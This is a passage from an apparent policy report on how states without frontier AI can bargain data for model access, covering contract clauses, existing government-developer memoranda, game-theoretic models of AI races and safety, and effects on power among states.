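An export licence is better than a company's assurance, but the Commerce Department can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A state should therefore ask Washington to name the grounds for doing so and to consult the state first. At present, the state may not even be able to learn the rules. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the unpublished White House framework leaves unclear whether developers may share the models it covers with foreign governments.

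A company can still promise to do what is within its power: apply for any licence the service needs, report a government order within hours, keep older models running if the order does not cover them, and return money or stop using data. The contract should state that these duties apply even when an order excuses the company from providing the model. Otherwise the state may lose both the access and the money or data it gave in exchange.

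### Clauses worth negotiating

Staged delivery limits how much the trailing state loses if the leader defaults. In the earlier bargaining example, access cost the leader 5 to supply and was worth 20 more to the state than its open-weight model. If the state hands over all its data on the first day, the leader can save 5 by defaulting, and the state loses 20. If the two sides instead divide the deal into four equal periods, a leader that defaults at the start saves 1.25 but gets no more data, and the state loses only 5 before it can stop delivering.

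The arrangement is weakest in the last period, because no further data depends on the leader's good behaviour. If the state expects the leader to default in that period, it will withhold the last batch. The leader then has no reason to keep its side of the bargain in the third period, and the whole arrangement can collapse. The leader can prevent this by placing a deposit with a bank in a third country. A deposit slightly above 1.25 makes a default unprofitable, but the state should ask for 5, which would cover its loss. Simultaneous exchange is simpler where possible, as when both sides receive a copy of the same trained weights on the same day.

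A model running on servers inside the country can keep working through a broken cable or a commercial dispute, provided it does not need regular permission from the developer's computers. The contract should require the model to work offline for a set period, with a test every year. The US government may refuse to let the weights leave, or may demand guards and inspections. Those demands are reasonable, since a theft could end the bargain for good. When Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain's atomic programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy in 1950, Britain lost what small chance it had at that time of a joint weapons programme with the United States.

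**Notice before suspension.** Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026, which is too little to help a hospital. A state should measure how long its services need to move to a fallback and ask for somewhat more notice than that. The developer can accept a notice period for its own decisions, such as retiring a model. Only Washington can accept one for an export order, and it will want an exception for emergencies. The agreement can at least require Washington to explain the emergency to a named official and to review the suspension after, for example, 14 days.

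**Compensation.** Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. A state that provides data instead of money may have paid no fees, so its compensation could be close to nothing. The contract should put a money value on the data and set a fixed payment for each week without access. Developers will resist open-ended liability for a decision they do not control, but they may accept a capped sum or insure against the liability.

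The agreement should include a clause that stops data deliveries automatically when the state loses access, whoever is at fault. Otherwise the state has to prove a breach first, and a developer that cuts off access to obey an export order may not have committed one. The clause should exempt information that protects lives, such as warnings of a disease outbreak.

Without inspections, a state cannot know whether a developer has used the data for another model or passed it to the military. Developers will not open their training systems to a foreign government, but an independent auditor could examine the records and report only whether the use matched the licence.

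**Exit terms.** The agreement should settle who keeps the cleaned data and the trained weights, how long the service continues while the state changes supplier, and what happens if another company buys the developer. The Royal Free hospital used its kidney app for only a few years before Google closed it. Chatham House recommends that states that rely on several suppliers set money aside and negotiate with alternatives in advance. This is probably the most useful precaution, because it does not depend on the leader keeping any promise.

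### What current agreements contain

In December 2025 Britain announced that its scientists would get priority access to Google DeepMind's advanced AI tools. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) covers systems for designing algorithms, studying genes and forecasting weather. It also offers UK AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models. The two sides will identify priority datasets for AI to use in fields such as fusion energy, so the memorandum has the beginnings of an exchange of data for access.

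The UK deal lasts 36 months but is "voluntary, not legally binding". It has no clauses on notice, compensation, inspection or exit, and its data terms require only compliance with privacy law and a separate agreement for personal data. It offers British scientists priority access without specifying how much they get or when. According to the UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the department and the company still had to determine what priority access would involve.

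The White House cut UK AISI off from new American models in September 2026, nine months after the memorandum. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again in October, but the memorandum gave Britain no legal claim to those models.

The UK government's earlier *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is no stronger. It is also voluntary, and states only that the two "may" expand their exchange of technical information.

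Chile has committed itself to even less. Its science ministry and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in November 2026 to explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and help start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum specifies no investment or purchase and leaves each side's contribution to be decided later. A US Commerce Department export programme supports the deal. This support may help with licences but does not guarantee them.

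These memoranda are not necessarily bad bargains. None of them obliges a government to hand over a particular dataset, so Britain and Chile have given up little and can learn what the companies are like to work with. The danger is that officials might start delivering valuable data because a press release has led them to think their access is secure.

Some agreements go further. In May 2026, Malta arranged for its citizens to get free access to a paid version of ChatGPT, according to Constantin. This is a definite benefit, but it covers only ordinary use. The Emirates' Stargate deal covers advanced models, but the Emirates did not give data in exchange. The G7 talks about "trusted partners" have produced no public binding text. No published agreement appears to guarantee a foreign state access to frontier AI over Washington's objection. Secret ones may exist, though the atomic agreements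 suggest that secrecy would make them less reliable.

### Signs that a bargain is failing

A government that has begun to deliver data should worry if it notices any of the following:

- The leader takes every delivery on time but describes its own duties as premature.
- Officials on the two sides give different answers when asked what "priority" or "full cooperation" covers.
- New models reach the leader's own hospitals and banks some weeks before they reach the partner's, and the delay grows with each release.
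- The developer starts paying for substitutes for the data, or asks for the whole archive at once to save time.
- A bill in the leader's legislature would restrict access, and its sponsors have never heard of the agreement.
- The company's lawyers will no longer confirm in writing that it may lawfully provide the service.
- The state's own staff have not practised with the fallback system for a year.

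## What the terms do to the leader's incentives to race and to take risks

Even a bargain that both sides keep can affect countries outside it. If a trailing state's data helps one developer pull further ahead of another, the wider lead changes how much each can gain by cutting corners on safety. The mathematical models of AI races below show how the size of a lead affects the temptation to take risks, but none of them includes data, so applying them to a data deal takes some guesswork.

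The racers in these models are leaders such as the United States and China, or their companies. The front-runner is the racer ahead, and the runner-up is the one behind it. Most trailing states are not in the race, but they can help one of the racers.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

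A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the front-runner always wins, and it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e. If the front-runner took any more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake.

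| Front-runner's lead | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

These figures show why a narrow lead over a hated rival is dangerous, but they are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the smallest advantage in score settles the race. Adding teams raises the risk, since the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and e is 1, the average risk is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five.

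### Which racer the data helps

Suppose the front-runner has a lead of 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. A trailing state has data that would add 0.1 to the capability of any developer that trained on it. If only the front-runner gets the data, its lead doubles and the risk falls to 60 per cent. If only the runner-up gets it, the two are level, the winner takes no precautions, and disaster is certain. If both get it, the lead stays at 0.1 and the risk stays at 80 per cent.

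Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss data, so this is an inference from their model, and it depends on assumptions that may be wrong, including that the dataset is small. If the dataset raised the runner-up's capability by 0.3, the runner-up would be 0.2 ahead, and the risk would again fall to 60 per cent.

Another assumption is that the deal leaves enmity, e, unchanged. An exclusive licence that keeps data from China could make the rivals more hostile. If the licence doubled the front-runner's lead to 0.2 but also raised e from 0.5 to 1, the risk would return to 80 per cent.

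Sharing the winnings makes the racers more cautious. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a rule that the winner must give a share t of its prize to good causes. The racers then behave as if their enmity were e(1 − t)/(1 − tw) instead of e, where w measures how much they mind those causes getting the money, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If the winner gives away half the prize and w is 0.2, enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as enmity of 0.28 without the rule, and a front-runner with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36.

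Access for trailing states could be one of these causes. Beijing would presumably mind less if an American developer's gains went to African clinics than if they went to NATO armies, so civilian access should reduce the pressure more than military access. But the effect of any one data deal would be tiny, since giving away a twentieth of the prize raises safety only from 0.20 to 0.21.

Computing power is the closest thing to data in these models. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a small lead no longer guarantees a win. They ask which developer an outsider should subsidise.

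The effect of the terms on safety depends mainly on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of computing power. If safety gets much harder, subsidising the stronger developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, but subsidising neither is safest. If safety gets only a little harder and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because a wider gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners.

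A subsidy to one developer reliably brings safety only if it is so large that the others can hardly compete. A single archive of scans or drone footage is far too small for that, so the advice to help the front-runner is weaker than it looks in the simpler model. A state that cares mostly about safety might do best to keep its data out of the race. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them.

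### Why a runner-up may deploy too early

Being far behind can make a racer reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state may learn more about the technology over time. In each period, it decides whether to deploy or wait, and whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

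Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the runner-up is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. Suppose also that winning is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and losing 1 − e, where e is larger the more hostile it is to its rival. Deploying is the better choice if 0.3e > 0.11(1 − e), which holds when e is above about 0.27. The runner-up therefore waits unless it is too hostile to its rival to tolerate losing.

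In the full model, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the runner-up's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. If either condition fails, the runner-up holds back and a tie is more dangerous. Outsiders might therefore reduce the risk by helping the runner-up catch up, or by helping the front-runner get so far ahead that its rival gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity may work better.

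Combat data seems to fit this model better than the first one. If Ukrainian footage gives Western armies better autonomous drones, Russia is hostile enough, and has the engineers, to respond by fielding its own before testing them properly. But it may well do that anyway while the war lasts, so the data could add little risk.

Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using the weapon. The same could happen when a trailing state offers test results for autonomous weapons. The problem disappears if the technology is already fairly safe, or if the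 states are so hostile that they would deploy it regardless.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also share technology with its rival to stop the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, works out when such a pact would hold without anyone to enforce it.

One of the two players starts with more knowledge. In each period both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The player with more knowledge then decides how much to share. Both players benefit from knowledge they have in common, while knowledge that only one has benefits that player alone. Any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. The player who makes it gets a reward in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

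Under the pact, the runner-up stops its research. Each time the front-runner makes a new discovery, it gives the runner-up an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The front-runner keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either cheats, both return to racing permanently.

In one worked case, the front-runner has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. The pact holds only if the front-runner leads by exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the runner-up has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a lead of three or more, the front-runner is so likely to win that it won't share. If losing is worth −1 instead, the pact fails whatever the lead, because the front-runner has too little to lose by racing.

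When accidents would do enough harm, the front-runner will share even with a distant runner-up to keep it from causing one. When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a distant runner-up gives up the race even without a pact.

Paying the runner-up to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. As the paid runner-up falls further behind, its threat to resume the race weakens, and at some point the front-runner can stop paying. The runner-up expects this and quits the deal earlier, and because the front-runner expects that too, the deal may never start. Shared knowledge keeps the runner-up close enough to resume racing, which gives the front-runner a reason to keep to the deal.

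Stafford and Trager mention that the front-runner could instead let the other side use its technology over the internet. They do not analyse this option, but it looks more like payment than shared knowledge, because the user gets no closer to building its own model. Most trailing states could not enter the race anyway. Their nearest equivalent to the runner-up's threat would be to withhold data that the developer continually needs, and few have such data. The pact fits China better, or a European joint project if it ever gets close to the frontier.

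Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology. Several countries that were close to building a bomb insisted on that promise, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies finding that states given civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb. Frontier AI would make that problem harder, since the same model can write software for a hospital and for a missile.

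### What rivals know about each other

Some terms, such as early testing by a foreign institute, reveal how capable a developer's models are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 0.5, and enmity between the teams (e) set to 1, the average risk is 75 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 83 per cent if every team knows all the capabilities.

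A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gives a more favourable answer. In this model, states that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Publishing capabilities makes the race safer than letting each state know only its own, unless a small advantage nearly decides who wins. Stafford and Trager similarly object to the older model that doing slightly more than a rival does not guarantee victory when nobody knows exactly what it takes to build a transformative AI.

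Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider two developers who have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research allows. If each can hide a new model until deployment, either can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement holds only if the delay between building and deploying is short enough. Outside testers could shorten the time a developer can hide its progress, but only if they tell the rival what they find. The published findings promised in the Paris declaration might help a little, but private briefings to an allied government would not.

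### How sharing shortens a lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a front-runner can pause for safety before the runner-up catches up. The runner-up advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the front-runner. In Gan's main scenario, it starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. Once the front-runner pauses, the runner-up has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

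Halving diffusion would extend the front-runner's lead to 14.9 months. The front-runner could then pause for longer, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the lead, so a similar increase should shorten it by roughly as much. Gan chose these scenario figures or derived them from other people's judgements, and they are not estimates for the United States and China.

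A front-runner has a reason to prefer some forms of access over others, because some are more likely to leak its methods or model weights. A foreign hospital that sends questions to a model learns little about the developer's methods, while foreign researchers who join the project learn many of them. Each partner that hosts the weights also gives rivals another place where they could steal them. Only what reaches the runner-up shortens the lead, so a leak to a friendly ministry does the front-runner little harm if it goes no further.

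Whether the front-runner would use a longer lead to be careful is another matter. In the main model of Fudenberg and Koh, each developer chooses its speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, between 0 and 1. Once the best model gets ahead of safety, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits. A developer's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. In the simplest case the danger is a constant, h:

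- if h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the developers race;
- if h is between that and (1 − g)a, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other;
- if h is higher still, only holding back is stable.

A front-runner that waits for safety research lets the runner-up catch up and gives up the lead that trailing nations' data might have helped it win. It may refuse to wait if its AI is already far ahead of safety research.

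With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so at a danger of 0.6 the developers could either race or hold back. If foreign data made progress more profitable for both developers, for instance by opening up the market for medical AI, and raised a to 2.4, the lower boundary would rise to 0.7 and they would race. If the deal instead paid for safety research and raised g to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and they would hold back. Applying the model to data is again an inference, but it suggests that a data deal's effect on profits could matter as much as its effect on the lead.

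A wide lead can also make a joint pause harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For the winner-takes-all case with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that two level states will each join a pause if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If one state leads by 0.2, the leader will join whatever the size of the harm, but the trailing state will join only if the harm is at least 3.6 times that value.

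Data that helps the leader could therefore make it more willing to pause but make its rival less willing. Sharing the benefits would make the rival more willing to pause. If the loser still got 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the rival's threshold would fall from 3.6 to 2.2.

### Why a leader admits partners or refuses them

A leading state and its companies may disagree about a data deal. The company gets the data and the customers, while its government worries more about rival states and may have to handle the consequences of a leak.

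| Consideration | Who cares most | Terms that strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| For: useful data | The company | Continuing deliveries and samples it can check |
| For: new markets | The company | Long purchase commitments and quick connection to electricity |
| For: fewer rivals | Both | A promise not to build a competing frontier model, with inspections |
| For: keeping data from a competitor | The government | An exclusive licence and controls on resale |
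| Against: leaks | Both | Weights stored abroad or foreign researchers on the project |
| Against: misuse | The government | Weaker safeguards or a right to pass the model on |
| Against: losing the lead | Both | Shared training methods, especially new ones |
| Against: slower decisions | The company | Foreign votes, vetoes or long notice periods |

New markets can speed up the race, because a developer can spend the revenue on its next training run. Guaranteeing computing capacity to a partner may slow the race slightly, since the developer cannot train models on the chips it has reserved. A trailing state that worries about the race could therefore ask for capacity instead of cash, although it would have to make sure the developer didn't buy more chips to replace the reserved ones.

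A leader has good reason to admit a state or group that might build a frontier model, because doing so could leave it with fewer rivals. A small country with a promising language laboratory gives up almost nothing by promising not to race, so the leader should offer little in return. A group's promise to abandon a serious joint project would be worth more. If the group accepted only ordinary use of a model in exchange, it would also give up its main bargaining threat, so it should insist on a steady transfer of knowledge.

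Keeping data from a competitor can justify a deal even if the data has only modest value to the buyer. A government might pay for an archive that its own developers barely need if it thinks a Chinese developer would gain a lot from it. The trailing state then has to consider whether exclusivity will make the rivals more hostile, since the harm would not fall on either party to the contract alone.

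The main argument for refusal is that a leak can't be undone. Washington cited concern about hostile users as a reason for its June 2026 order. Checks on users and a ban on passing the model on would address part of that concern, but a request for the weights would increase it.

Slower decisions hurt a developer with a rival close behind, but they may benefit everyone else if the partner uses the delay to find dangerous faults. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept 30 days of outside testing more easily than one whose rival is about to release a better model. Partners who want a right to test should therefore negotiate it while the lead is wide, and word it so that it still applies when the lead narrows.

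### Where the models are too simple

These models mostly treat each racer as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that politicians who want to win the next election may not do what is best for their country in the long run. Competition between companies in the same country also matters. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and a Chinese rival has 0.7. Data that adds 0.1 to the second American company leaves the American lead over China at 0.3 but ties the two American companies. In the first model, where only the gap between the top two counts, the winner would then take no precautions. The real effect should be milder, because rival American companies probably hate each other less than Washington and Beijing do, and one government can regulate both. But a trailing state that wants to help the United States still has to choose which American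 company gets its data.

The race also has no single prize, since companies have sold one generation of models after another and a rival that comes second can keep going. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model ends the race too early, at the first superintelligence, although a losing state might continue and cause the catastrophe itself. Data is also specialised, so a million eye scans may produce an excellent medical product without bringing its developer any closer to an AI that improves itself. Most civilian datasets probably affect the race too little to decide whether a state should sell them. Military data, and data that helps AI do research, deserve more caution.

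Several of the results also depend on knowing the size of the gap, which the racers themselves know only roughly. In the worked example of technology sharing, a player that mistook a gap of two discoveries for three would break a pact that benefited it. Stafford and Trager show, however, that some pacts survive even if one side cannot observe the other's research.

A trailing state will know even less about the gap than the racers do, but it can still ask for terms that depend little on who is ahead, such as money or data for safety research. In Gan's example, an agreement to pause holds for 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both sides also commit to the same verified safety research. The warning about making weapons slightly safer still applies, so the state should focus its help on testing models and finding their faults, and be more careful with research that would mainly make a dangerous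 weapon easier to deploy.

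## What the terms do to the distribution of power among states

Most trailing states cannot enter the race between the leaders, but the terms they accept affect how far behind they end up. A state can grow richer by using foreign AI and still fall further behind the country that supplies it, or become easier for that country to coerce.

### Who invents and who copies

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, turned Posner's idea of a temporary technological lead into a formula for wages. In the model, a leader keeps inventing goods that only it can make until a follower learns how. The follower's lower wages then let it take over production.

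Each year the leader adds new goods at a rate v, measured against the number of goods that already exist. The follower learns to make a fraction t of the goods that only the leader could make until then, so the average delay is 1/t years. In the long run, the leader has v/t goods to itself for every good the follower can make. The derivation in *The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the leader's wage relative to the follower's:

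wA/wB = (v/t)^(1−θ) × (LA/LB)^(θ−1)

Here A is the leader, B is the follower, w is the wage and L is the number of workers. The constant θ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily consumers substitute one good for another. Workers in both countries are equally productive, so the leader's higher wages come from its temporary monopoly on new goods. The formula applies only when its result is above 1.

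Suppose the leading and trailing countries have equally many workers, θ is 0.5, v is 0.4 and t is 0.1, so copying takes ten years on average. The ratio v/t is 4, and workers in the leading country earn √4, or two, times as much as workers in the trailing country. If the trailing country trades its data and the leading country uses it to invent faster, raising v to 0.9, the leading country's workers earn three times as much. If the trailing country instead trades its data for training that halves the copying delay, raising t to 0.2, the leading country's workers earn only 1.41 times as much.

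The table also shows a typical worker's well-being, calculated from the model's utility function at a moment when the countries can make the numbers of goods listed.

| | Goods only the leader can make | Goods the follower can make | Wage ratio | Follower's worker | Leader's worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 400 | 100 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Leader invents faster | 900 | 100 | 3.00 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
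| Follower learns faster | 333 | 167 | 1.41 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

A worker in the leading state gains 100 per cent when the data speeds up invention, but loses about 5 per cent when the trailing state learns faster. A worker in the trailing state gains a third in both cases. The leading state therefore has good reason to sell the use of its models while refusing to teach anyone how to build them.

Using a model does not by itself raise t, which counts only what the follower can make. A ministry that rents a model over the internet is buying one of the leader's new goods. The model may still make workers more productive, and if it doubled output per worker in the follower alone, the wage ratio in the original case would fall from 2 to 1.41. But the leader's companies will usually have the model at least as early as anyone else's, and the ratio would stay at 2 if output per worker doubled in both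 countries. Using the model narrows the gap only if it also helps the follower learn, for instance if its engineers use a coding model to master an industry they could not enter before. Placing researchers with the developer or fine-tuning models at home is a more direct way to learn.

Krugman fixed the rates of invention and copying in advance, which can mislead. In *Endogenous Product Cycles*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) let companies decide how much to invent and copy. Inventors must recover their development costs before someone copies the product, and copiers must recover the cost of learning to make it. When the number of workers in each region changes, relative wages in this model move in the opposite direction from those in Krugman's. The effect of a data deal could be similarly hard to predict, because faster copying may change how much the leader invests in its next AI model.

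### Control of a hub

A state's position depends on more than wages. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. These companies could not ignore the sanctions because they needed the American financial system. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how this kind of power arises in *Weaponized Interdependence*.

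Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to make countries depend on one another, with several hubs and imbalances that would shrink over time. Farrell and Newman reply that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that can make the companies at the hub cooperate.

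"Weaponized Interdependence" compares the internet with the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies could monitor the banking network and shut countries out of it, as long as they agreed. Washington could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring them to cut off another state.

AI looked more like the internet until June 2026, when Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed that the US government could use the chokepoint too, without the agreement from allies that it needed for the banking network.

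The hub can also observe its users. If a power company asks a foreign model to look for faults in its control system, the provider can learn from its records which equipment the company uses and what worries it. A promise of uninterrupted service does not prevent this, so such work should be done on the state's own machines.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China. A supplier in that position can ask a state for more than money, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments or changes in what it buys. The United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind.

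A data owner that makes developers train on its premises controls a small hub of its own, because it can cut off their access. Ukraine can refuse the next training run on Avengers Labs, much as Washington can refuse another month of access to a model. But a hub gives its owner little power if buyers can get the data elsewhere, and the drone footage on sale in Virginia shows that some can.

States without a hub have other sources of influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes "technological swing states", which gain leverage by dealing with both Washington and Beijing but cannot impose rules on the whole system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) emphasises markets and regulation, which can influence how companies deploy a model even where nobody can regulate its creation. Either source of influence can help a state get more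 for its data, but neither would have kept Fable 5 running in June.

### Who can exclude whom

A trailing state can get access through a separate deal with one leader, a club with common rules, or joint ownership of a model.

| Pattern | Who can exclude a trailing state | Whom it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deals with one leader | The leader's government or the developer | The leader, but only from its own data |
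| Club with common rules | The other members, and in practice whoever runs the servers | Outsiders and rule-breakers, if enough members agree |
| Joint ownership | A majority of the owners, from future versions | Outsiders and, with a majority, other owners |

Separate deals are quick, and each state can ask for exactly what it needs. But they leave the leader at the centre, where it can offer each partner a little less because another is waiting. Partners make this easier when they keep their terms secret, since none can tell what the others received.

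In a club, every member would accept the same conditions and get the same access. One condition could be meeting safety standards. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses this idea as a way to draw countries into international agreements. The club could also require a vote before anyone suspends a member, but this would protect a small state from a sudden dispute with Washington only if Washington respected the vote.

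Spreading control of the hub would offer firmer protection. SWIFT, the main banking message network, has its headquarters in Belgium, so European governments have a say when Washington wants to disconnect a country's banks. A club could place servers in several member countries and let local staff run them. No single government could then cut off everyone's access, although the leader could still withhold new versions.

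A club can leave outsiders worse off than separate deals would. If the "trusted partners" that the G7 discussed at Evian had become a formal group, a country outside it might have found no company willing to negotiate with it, however useful its data was.

States that jointly own a model are the hardest to cut off, because each can keep a copy of the finished model. The joint model that some mid-sized economies have considered would therefore give its members more secure access than any promise from a leading state. The owners could still exclude a member from the next version, and an outside chip supplier could stop the project altogether. Voting rules matter a great deal to a state that contributes data instead of money. If votes are allotted by financial contribution, that state may supply data nobody else has and still be outvoted on who may use the model.

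### When three states sell the same data

Suppose three states hold interchangeable datasets. The leader needs only one, which is worth 100 to it, and supplying a dataset costs a state 10. If the states bid separately, a rejected state will undercut any price well above 10, so the price falls towards 10 and the winner makes almost no profit.

If the three states sell through one office with the same bargaining power as the leader, the two sides split the gain of 90 equally. The price is 55, which is the supply cost of 10 plus half the gain. After paying the supply cost, each of the three keeps 15.

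The coalition is fragile because a member that secretly offered its data for 50 would keep 40 instead of 15. The coalition must also include every state with a good substitute. If two stay together and the third sells alone, competition pushes the price back towards 10. The coalition also cannot stop the leader from making its own substitute. If that would cost 40, the leader can gain 60 without a deal, and splitting the remaining gain equally gives a price of only 25. More buyers would not end the competition among sellers, since one state can license the same data to all of them.

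A coalition can even be a mistake when the datasets complement each other. Suppose the leader needs all three datasets, which are worth 100 together and cost 30 to supply. Each state can then block the deal. If all four parties bargain as equals, each gets a quarter of the gain of 70, so the states receive 52.5 between them. If the states negotiate as one party, they receive only half, or 35. But separate talks carry the risk that one state asks for too much and nobody gets anything.

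A coalition suits states with similar data, but even these states face several practical obstacles. They may disagree about how to divide the money. A small country will want equal shares, a large one will want payment per record, and a country with carefully corrected records will object to both. They may also want different things. For example, a state under attack wants a cyber model this year, while its partner wants cheap school software and can wait.

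A leading state can draw members away from a bloc of trailing states with offers that have nothing to do with data. The United States' separate health agreements with African governments have already made it harder for those governments to hold a common position on virus samples at the WHO. A member that depends on the leading state for weapons or medicine may have to accept such an offer even if it loses money on the data.

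Cheating is hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place. The members could put all their data in one training centre and require developers to go there. The host country would then control a hub, so the members would have to agree on who runs the centre.

Privacy laws also hinder coalitions. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes how governments' rules on data leaving the country differ. The EU lets personal data flow freely only to places whose protection it judges adequate, and by 2024 it had approved fifteen. India allows transfers except to countries on a government list. China reviews certain transfers for security, and foreign companies complain that they cannot tell which data it considers "important". A coalition with members from all three systems could struggle to write a single licence, let alone set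 common prices.

A government with a large market might hold a coalition together. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest India, describing it as the largest open market for technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market. They want researchers to examine whether India could use that position to get terms that also help poorer countries. India could instead use it to get a better deal only for itself.

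### Whether data deals close the gap

Optimists such as Steckler and Winter-Levy believe a data owner can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting place in its partners' plans if it keeps them coming back.

Critics see an old pattern in which poor countries export raw material and buy back the finished product. Aaronson cites a World Bank argument that lower-income countries lack the infrastructure and skills to capture and value their data. They have to import data analysis to keep their other goods competitive. If a country exports hospital records and then pays a yearly fee for a diagnostic system trained on them, the foreign developer keeps the better-paid work and becomes more skilled at it.

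Unlike copper ore, data stays with its owner after the sale, but the owner needs skilled people to make use of it. Moorfields Eye Hospital could help build its own model because it could work with researchers at University College London. A rural health service with the same scans but no machine-learning researchers would have kept the legal right to use them but gained little from it.

In Krugman's model, both sides of the dispute can be right. When the leader invented faster, the follower's worker went from 3 to 4, which supports the optimists, but the leader's worker went from 6 to 12. The follower's gain matters more to a government worried about clinics and schools, while the wider gap matters more to one worried about its army or its ability to refuse the next demand. A state can therefore sign a deal that helps its economy but weakens its independence.

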